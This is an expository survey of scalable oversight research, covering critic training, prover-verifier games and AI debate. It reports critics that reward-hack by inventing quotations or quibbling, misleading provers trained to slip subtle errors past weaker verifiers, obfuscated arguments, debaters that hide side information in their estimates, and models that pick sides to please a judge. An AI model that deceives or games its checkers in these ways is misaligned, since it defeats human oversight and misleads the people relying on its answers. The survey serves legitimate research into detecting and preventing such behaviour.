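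Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw critics develop in this way at Google DeepMind. Their critic objected to solutions of math problems, and a weaker language model decided whether each solution's final answer was correct. If the generator received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only faults that affected the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the generator had in fact skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The critic behaved the same way when it was instructed to make the strongest case against the solution.

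The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. It also used bold text and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. A program could catch the made-up quotations by searching for them in the solution, much as RLAC's validator confirms that a sentence makes the disputed claim. Quibbles about wording are harder to screen out because they may be technically correct.

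Even with these habits, the critic on balance improved the generator's accuracy. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helps a weak judge when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

### Rewarding critics for agreeing

An obvious remedy is to reward the critic for agreeing with correct answers too. One way to do this is to let the generator revise its answer after reading the critique, and reward the critic if the revision is correct. Both models are then rewarded when the final answer is right, so the critic is trained to help the generator rather than oppose it.

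*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of reward makes critics either too timid or too aggressive, depending on the details. The table assumes that an objection leads the generator to correct a wrong answer 30 percent of the time and to make a right one wrong 50 percent of the time, while agreement changes nothing. It shows how sure the critic must be that the answer is wrong before objecting has a higher expected reward than agreeing. The percentages are calculated from these assumed rates, using the paper's reward rules.

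| Critic's reward | Objecting pays if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 if the revised answer is correct | 62.5% |
| 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one | 25% |
| 1 for a correct verdict on the original answer | 50% |

In training on grade-school math problems, critics with the top row's reward mostly encouraged the generator to keep its answers, including wrong ones. Subtracting the original answer's correctness from the reward did not help. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the critic writes, so it does not change the 62.5 percent threshold. Critics with the second row's reward corrected more errors but did little to stop the generator from changing right answers to wrong ones. Under each of these rewards, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

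Xi and colleagues therefore trained their critic in two stages. In the first, it learned only to give correct verdicts, including agreeing with correct answers. In the second, its reward depended on whether both the revised answer and the verdict were correct, and a KL penalty kept it close to the first-stage critic. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9 percent on tasks like those in training and 5.7 percent on other tasks. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both correct verdicts and useful revisions.

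Other rules differ mainly in how they treat critiques that change nothing. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward when a wrong answer becomes right and the largest penalty when a right answer becomes wrong. It gives a smaller reward for keeping a right answer and only a slight penalty for staying wrong, because a heavy penalty could teach the model to change its answers blindly. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, and treats feedback that leads to no improvement as neutral. The critic earns a separate reward for scoring correct proposals high and incorrect ones low, so it doesn't have to invent advice for an answer that is already right.

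A critic can also reach a correct verdict through a bad argument. If it calls a solution wrong because of a step that is fine, but the solution contains a different error, the critic still earns the reward for a correct verdict. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reduces this problem by having the model revise its answer several times after reading the same critique. The critic's reward increases as more of these revisions are correct, since a critique that identifies the real error should lead to more correct revisions. Adding this reward to the one for verdicts improved both the model's critiques and its answers.

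All these rules depend on knowing during training which answers are correct, and where developers know that, they can also train the generator directly with RLVR. RLAC needs only a validator that can check individual claims or test cases. A critic trained where the answers are known could still be useful elsewhere, as CriticGPT was on tasks other than code.

A critic that reaches the right verdict may still fail to convince a judge of it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics against a fixed generator, using the correct answers to set the rewards. A critic rewarded for the accuracy of its own verdict learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Another, rewarded only when the weaker judge reached the correct verdict, improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's decisions were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its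 verdict too rarely.

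## Solutions a weaker model can check

A checker's job is easier if the generator writes solutions whose mistakes are easy to see. In a *prover-verifier game*, a generator called the *prover* learns to write solutions that a weaker model, the *verifier*, can judge correctly. The opponent is a misleading prover, which writes wrong solutions designed to pass. (Prover-estimator debate is a different game, despite its name.)

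The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a trustworthy verifier with little computing power has to decide whether to believe a powerful prover that may be lying. A good proof system has two properties:

- *Completeness*. If the claim is true, some prover can convince the verifier.
- *Soundness*. If the claim is false, no prover can.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns reward when the verifier says yes, whatever the correct answer is. The prover is therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and for misleading it when the correct answer is no.

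### Why the verifier should commit first

One of their tasks was to decide whether a small grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover to indicate which part.

Suppose the verifier commits to a rule before the prover chooses its strategy: look where the prover says, and answer yes only if there is a blue plus there. The prover then does best by giving the true location whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that in an idealized version of this game, where the verifier commits before either player sees the question, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. (This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and allows for the other's best response.)

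If the prover commits first, it does best by sending uninformative messages. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If half the grids contain a blue plus and the messages are uninformative, the verifier's best answer is always 0.5, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier answer 0.9 when there is a plus and 0.1 when there isn't, the prover's average loss rises to 1.2.

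The game also fails if the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, because the rule can then just be the answer to that question. If both players commit at the same time, the good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one where the verifier ignores the prover.

Anil and colleagues tested their trained verifier by freezing it and training the prover further to fool it. All of the verifier's yes answers were still correct. When the same attack was used on a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, all of its yes answers were wrong.

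The theory is more fragile than these results suggest. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved that if some of the original restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed, equilibria need not be valid proof systems. They proposed a game that minimizes the worst-case error and lets the verifier ask questions over several turns. With GPT-4o as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the game improved the verifier's accuracy at detecting bugs in code by about 11 percent over training it alone. Some of that gain may come from a weak baseline, since a change to the training procedure made the verifier trained alone much more accurate.

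### Training in rounds

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to written solutions of grade-school math problems. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover had used roughly a thousand times as much computing power in pretraining as the verifier. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier starts again from its initial state and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using the same formula as a reward model. Its training data come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
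2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it. A single model plays both provers, with a prompt that asks for either a helpful solution or one with a subtle flaw.

Keeping the verifier fixed in the second phase imitates a game in which the verifier commits first. The table gives the prover's reward, where v is a solution's score minus the average score of solutions to the same problem in the same role.

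| Role | Solution | Score above average | Score at or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | v | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −v | −1 |
| Misleading | Right | −v | −1 |
| Misleading | Wrong | v | −1 |

This rule puts being convincing ahead of being right. A helpful prover loses more for a right solution that scores just below average than for a wrong one that scores just above it. A more obvious rule, which gave the verifier's score if the solution suited the prover's role and a fixed penalty otherwise, worked less well. Under that rule, helpful and misleading solutions remained so different in style that a very small discriminator could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then do well by recognizing the style, without learning to find mistakes. Under the rule in the table, the discriminator was close to guessing by the last round.

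The verifier became harder to fool. In later rounds, the misleading prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones, and so did most of the separate attackers that the researchers trained to test the verifier. Larger verifiers resisted attacks better. One with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, while one with a thousandth needed several more rounds before it could withstand them all.

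There seem to be limits on how small or large the verifier can be. When it was another ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

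The misleading prover's errors also became subtler. In one late example, two roommates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution's only error is that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the roommates buy four gallons instead of three. Solutions like this could help train critics, much like the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT. But Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill could carry over to manipulating people.

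### Human checkers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

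With the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. This result is fairly solid because it is based on 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgments. However, the wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not solutions designed to mislead.

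The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, whose accuracy fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain part of the decline. If the decline is real, the training that made the verifier harder to fool also made people easier to fool. That would not be surprising, since the verifier trained on each round's misleading solutions with the right answers, while the contractors never learned whether they had judged correctly.

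### The legibility tax

A solution is *legible* if a checker can reliably tell whether it is correct. The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when its solutions must also be legible. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the prover trained only for correctness reached about 80 percent accuracy and the helpful prover about 60 percent, a tax of 20 percentage points. The helpful prover improved only about half as much from training as the prover trained only for correctness.

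Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, then froze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer. In its misleading role, it also receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, as before.

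For each solution, the translator writes four versions in a given role. Let v′ be the number of standard deviations by which a version's score exceeds the average of the four. The reward is:

- −2 if the answer doesn't suit the role, or if the score is at or below average;
- −v′ if the score is above average and the faithful translator is rewriting a wrong solution;
- v′ for any other version with an above-average score.

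The second line is presumably meant to discourage convincing versions of wrong solutions, but does so only weakly. Among four scores, none can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so a convincing version of a wrong solution still earns more than an unconvincing one. This matters because the solver got 43 percent of the test problems wrong.

Kim and Lee proved that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here means only that the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is correct, so the solver can still make mistakes. But the proof assumes that the verifier could in principle classify every solution correctly, which is a strong assumption for a small model.

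They tested the method on grade-school math, with Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The tax almost disappeared, as expected when the translator only has to copy the answer. The 22.3 percent for the ordinary game probably overstates the benefit, because that prover had to write its checkable solution without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused some of the loss.

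It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but in one of their examples a reader still has to solve the last part of the problem to know which of two translations is right. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver multiplies to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation also gets 126 but then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The misleading translation has the same two steps but answers 126.

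### From small models to people

Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to write for a small verifier also helped people, but they tested only simple math problems. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives some reason to expect that the benefit depends on the subject. The researchers gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weak models then reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to produce less helpful reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh in helpfulness. Kimi K2 was an exception: it tied for third in accuracy but ranked first in helpfulness. None of these models had trained in a prover-verifier game.

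In math, when a model's reasoning was more helpful in this sense, weak models raised fewer false alarms when checking it, with a correlation of about 0.9. On graduate-level science questions, there was no reliable benefit after accounting for the length of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues think the weak models lacked the necessary facts, which clear steps cannot supply. The same could be true of a person checking work outside their field, but this study had no human checkers either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people can make mistakes even when they know what to check.

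### Training without known answers

Kirchner and colleagues needed ground truth both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, since a misleading solution is rewarded only if it is wrong. Using the verifier's own outputs instead would be circular, for the reason Moya and colleagues gave about flawed checkers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on problems with known answers would still write legible solutions to other problems, but they did not test this.

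Expert grades can replace known answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on mathematical proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. Because a verifier could predict the right grade while inventing faults, they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real. They then automated the grading of new proofs:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof many times, and the second model checks every fault it reports.
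2. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade hold up, the proof gets that grade.
3. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely, and spot checks found that its grades agreed well with expert judgment. The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a flawed solution still gets a perfect grade if the verifier misses the error every time, and the method had no misleading prover to search for such errors. The verifier was also as large as the generator, so the experiment doesn't show that a much weaker verifier could grade solutions without known answers.

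Some evidence suggests that checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models solve difficult math problems and then check their own work, and each was more accurate at judging steps than at writing them. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as problems get harder, verifiers reject more correct solutions, while their ability to spot wrong ones shows no clear trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so when their own answer was wrong, they rejected the correct one.

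## The debate game

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier has to find the mistakes in a solution by itself. Debate gives the judge help from a second model, as capable as the first, that earns reward by pointing the mistakes out. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed this game:

1. Two models see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
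4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most useful true information.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each model trains to maximize its probability of winning.

The debaters can train through self-play. Because human time is expensive, a reward model can learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most debates.

Irving and colleagues intended the game for training models. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer without a debate, because the model has learned to give answers it can defend. Much of the later work instead has existing models debate at the time of use and measures whether the judge gets more answers right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) takes this approach, so it gives no direct evidence about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024)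 does train the debaters.

Results on debate may not carry over between training and use. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit during use came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals changed little. Rebuttals could still matter in training by discouraging a model from making claims that an opponent could refute.

### Following one disagreement

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists all the merits of both places. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost for abandoning Alaska. The possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and a debate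 follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

With numbers, this can be made exact. Suppose a list has 1,024 entries that add up to 51,200. Alice states the correct total, Bob says 51,300, and the judge has time to look up only one entry. Each round then has three steps:

1. Each debater states the sum of the first half of the list and the sum of the second half.
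2. The judge checks that each debater's two sums add up to the total that debater gave.
3. The debaters pick a half on which they disagree, and it becomes the list for the next round.

They must disagree about at least one half, because their totals would match if they agreed on both. Suppose Alice gives sums of 25,000 and 26,200 for the two halves, while Bob gives 25,000 and 26,300. They continue with the second half, which has 512 entries, then with 256 of those, and so on. After ten rounds one entry is left. Alice says it is 47, Bob says it is 147, and the judge looks it up and finds 47. The judge has done 20 additions instead of 1,023. A list of a million entries would take twenty rounds.

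Bob cannot escape detection by choosing his false sums cleverly. If his total is wrong, at least one of his half-sums is wrong too, and the same holds in every round until a single entry remains.

The final check shows only that Bob was wrong about one entry. If Alice had claimed a false total of 51,250, the debate might still have ended on an entry she had right, and she would have won. But Bob could then have guaranteed a win by stating the true total. Since the true total beats every false one, both debaters do best to state it.

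The same halving works for other questions. The judge can settle how many prime numbers there are below some limit by testing a single number. If the dispute is about the result of a long computation, the debaters give the computation's state at the midpoint, and the judge eventually checks a single step. This simple version fails if the steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater could choose random events that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination.

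### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out which problems such a judge could settle. A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debate, this judge can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. A completed sudoku, for instance, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve.

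Debate lets an opponent respond to the proposed solution. Let H be the judge's rule, which returns 1 if Alice wins a debate about question q with statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. With best play, Alice wins if

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If Alice makes the only statement, this is the definition of NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formula covers PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes NP and is thought to be much larger. For example, PSPACE includes the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Two perfect players can settle this by playing the game, and the judge only has to apply the rules and count the score.

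The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Both debaters always find the best statement, even if this takes unlimited computing power.
- The judge's rule suits the problem, and the judge never misapplies it.
- The debaters cannot forge the evidence that the judge looks up.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) relaxes some of these assumptions. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, and it wins more often than not even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge's answers can be noisy, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. The paper leaves open the problems of systematic human biases and obfuscated arguments, in which a debater makes a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is.

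### The image experiment

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize a digit from six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random. Without a debate, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose between the two digits and was right 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

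These figures make debate look somewhat better than it was, because the judge had ten digits to choose from without debate and only two with it. In a fairer comparison, the researchers did not require the liar to name a digit in advance, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. Accuracy was then 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. This is still a substantial improvement, and the gap between the two versions shows how much it helps to make a liar commit to one answer.

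The experiment provides little evidence about debates in language, because the players could not lie about a pixel or use wording to make a weak case sound strong. They also did not learn to debate, since a search program chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations on the judge itself. The researchers had people play a similar game about photos of cats and dogs, with ordinary conversation and one revealed pixel per player. Lying proved extremely difficult, but these games were informal and not run as an experiment.

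### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly, which they call *debate query complexity*. This number can be very small if one debater works through the whole problem and the other picks out a single step for the judge to check.

Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or to the final output if it contradicts what Alice is arguing for. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the value of that gate and its two inputs. The total is

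log₂ s + 3

or about 23 bits for a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. They give a figure of about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. This is better read as a minimum, which applies whenever the answer depends on every bit of the input. If the judge's rule needs a circuit with as many gates as the cube of the input length, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still remarkably few.

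The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also requires both debaters to know the judge's rule in full, which they could not if the judge were a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both as open problems, along with tests with real models and questions that depend on human values. Counting bits does not measure how hard each one is to understand.

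*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a small experiment on what can go wrong when a judge checks only a few facts. Llama models debated 106 questions about fictional countries. The judge had not read the descriptions of the countries but could ask another model whether they supported a statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge (%) | 8B judge (%) |
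|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |

Sometimes the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement and then trusted the debater who had made it. At other times the checking model wrongly contradicted an honest statement. The judge chose what to check in these debates, and the check could be wrong, whereas in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol the opponent chooses and the check is always right. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this result comes from only 39 debates.

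### Whether lies are harder to defend

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this is true depends on the question, the rules and the judge.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a simple model in which each statement reveals one true fact and the judge updates correctly on the facts revealed. Suppose the question is whether six valves are all shut, and they are. Each debater can make three statements, and the judge initially gives each valve a 50 percent chance of being shut. The honest debater can show that three of the valves are shut, while the liar reveals unrelated facts. The judge then puts the probability that all six are shut at 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, and sides with the liar, who has said nothing false.

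The honest debater would win if she could claim that all six valves are shut and challenge her opponent to name an open one. The game with 1,024 entries relies on general claims of this kind, which Kovařík and Carey think are critical to debate's success. A liar can also win by stalling. If an objection takes one statement to make and three to answer, a liar can use up the honest debater's turns.

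In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They recorded which side each of four language models favored, then had the models argue both sides. All four were more persuasive when defending the side they favored, which fits the claim.

But the judge's own opinions might also explain this. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in about 85 percent of repeated debates, regardless of which model was arguing for it. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when defending those opinions, even if lying were no harder. And when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

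*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric can outweigh some of the evidence when humans judge debates. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, with one model accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

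The effect may be smaller across all debates, since the researchers kept only those in which the trick had swayed at least one of six language models. They also told the debaters to use these tricks, so the study does not show that training would produce them. However, training rewards whatever wins, and only 30 percent of the participants identified the side using a trick.

### Early objections

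Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training models to be convincing sounds a lot like training them to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the debaters could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They preferred to rely on an opponent who gains by exposing deception, a safeguard that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks.

A zero-sum reward removes the incentive for two copies of one model to cooperate during training, but it does not guarantee that they will compete. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) names this as a limitation of simple debate.

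Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and if both reach the same wrong answer, neither will challenge it. Using different models helps only partly. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), when two models from a collection of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third of the time expected by chance.

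Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, goes further and argues that debate between models with identical knowledge gains nothing over one model criticizing itself. In Young's model, the better debater can reach a score of K alone, the other's private knowledge has a value of η, and debate adds

√(K² + η²) − K

With K = 0.8, debate adds 0.2 if η is 0.6, but only 0.006 if η is 0.1, and nothing if η is zero. This formula assumes the judge can score every answer correctly, but debate is meant for judges who can't. In the example with 1,024 entries, even if both debaters had known the whole list, the judge would still have learned from the debate which total was right.

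Irving and colleagues discussed several other problems:

- People may believe whatever they want to hear. A majority vote among several judges might help, as might training judges or giving more weight to the better ones.
- A debate may never settle, because each new statement changes the judge's mind. Researchers can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement.
- Two honest debaters may forget how to refute lies, after which a liar would win for a while. As with GANs, training against past opponents might prevent this.

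A more recent objection applies even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a protocol in which one debater estimates the probabilities of many random steps. The judge rejects a challenged estimate only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. The debater can therefore still win while shifting its estimates slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over several rounds.

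### Turn order and choice of sides

When debaters take turns, speaking last can be an advantage. In the image experiment, the honest player won 90.4 percent of games when it moved second and 87.4 percent when it moved first. Carro and colleagues' judge favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large effect of turn order as a warning that the debate's outcome is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

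Speaking first seemed to help debaters persuade Liu and colleagues' human judges. The judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so some of the gap may come from the stories themselves.

One solution is for the debaters to write their statements simultaneously in each round, seeing only the previous rounds. Experimenters can then show the same statements to the judge in both orders and average the verdicts. However, the best strategy may then involve randomizing, which could make the game harder to learn, and neither debater can answer the other's final statement. Another solution is to hold two debates, reversing the order in the second, but this doubles the judge's reading.

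Experiments often assign the debaters opposite answers. One side is then always wrong, which makes it easy to measure whether the judge picks the correct answer. In training, however, assigning sides would give a model regular practice at defending falsehoods. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers so that neither has to lie, and hoped that both would learn to choose the truth.

Current models may instead choose a side to match the judge's views. Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, then asked which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when told nothing about the judge. Training might correct this tendency if the opponent could win by defending the truth, but would reinforce it if the judge's prejudice decided the debate.

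*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explores a cooperative alternative to debate. Models that work together have less reason to argue just to win, but if they also share a reward, they could again earn it by agreeing on something false.

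## Arguments too long to check

The debate about 1,024 entries works because the honest debater knows the correct sum of every part of the list, so she can always say which half her opponent got wrong. In many real arguments, a debater can be sure that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, which splits a false claim into many plausible parts so that neither debater can tell where the error is.

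Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They had already changed the rules to stop simpler tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. To prevent that trick, they introduced *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from the time of the statement, which does not know how the debate went afterwards. The new rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

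The dishonest debater starts with a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be strong enough to support her answer once the judge accepts it. She supports it with another subclaim chosen the same way, and repeats this many times. She doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

### One false step in a hundred

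Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and its conclusion holds only if all of them are correct. The judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one error. Neither debater can say where an error would be, so the judge checks steps at random. The table shows how likely the argument is to contain an error if every step checked is correct.

| Steps checked | Probability that the argument contains an error |
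|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 9% |

The honest debater can object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Accepting this objection would therefore defeat every honest argument of this kind, while rejecting it would let every obfuscated one win.

Random checks work much better on an argument whose conclusion still holds if a few steps are wrong. If the conclusion fails only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are false, then when it does fail, ten checks will find a false step about 90 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to check.

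Judges might be able to recognize some obfuscated arguments by their subject. A quick test can show that a 617-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but she can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody can efficiently work out. She could explain to the judge that factoring is notoriously hard, so her failure to find the error means little. Barnes and Christiano found no such warning sign in the physics arguments, where the honest ones were also long and fragile. One contained around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

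### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which prevents obfuscation by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The judge then checks only the step that the opponent disputes, as in the debate about a circuit.

An honest opponent can find any false step by checking the argument from start to finish, so its work is roughly proportional to the argument's length. This works only if the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about each step.

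People often disagree about a step, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a model reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn has to leave out those with clear flaws. It estimates that 75 percent of people would call a certain study flawed. If the opponent disputes this estimate, the researchers ask a sample of people, and the first model wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75 percent.

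Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the number of human judgments depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If shifting the probability of every judgment by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of judgments grows in proportion to K². For an argument of T steps, this saves human effort only if K is well below √T. The 100-step argument that fails if any step fails has a K of about 100, far above the limit of 10. (The constants are also enormous. Taken literally, the protocol as printed in the paper would need roughly 20 million human answers about one disputed step even if K is 1, so the result is about how the cost grows, not what it would be in practice.)

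A bigger limitation is the length of the written argument. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it solve a problem quickly, while an explanation that people could check would be far longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers splitting the argument into stages to avoid writing it all out. Suppose the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. If the opponent first picks one of the model's steps and the model explains only that one, the debate needs only 2,000 steps. But the opponent may not know which of the first 1,000 steps to pick, which is the same problem that obfuscated arguments cause.

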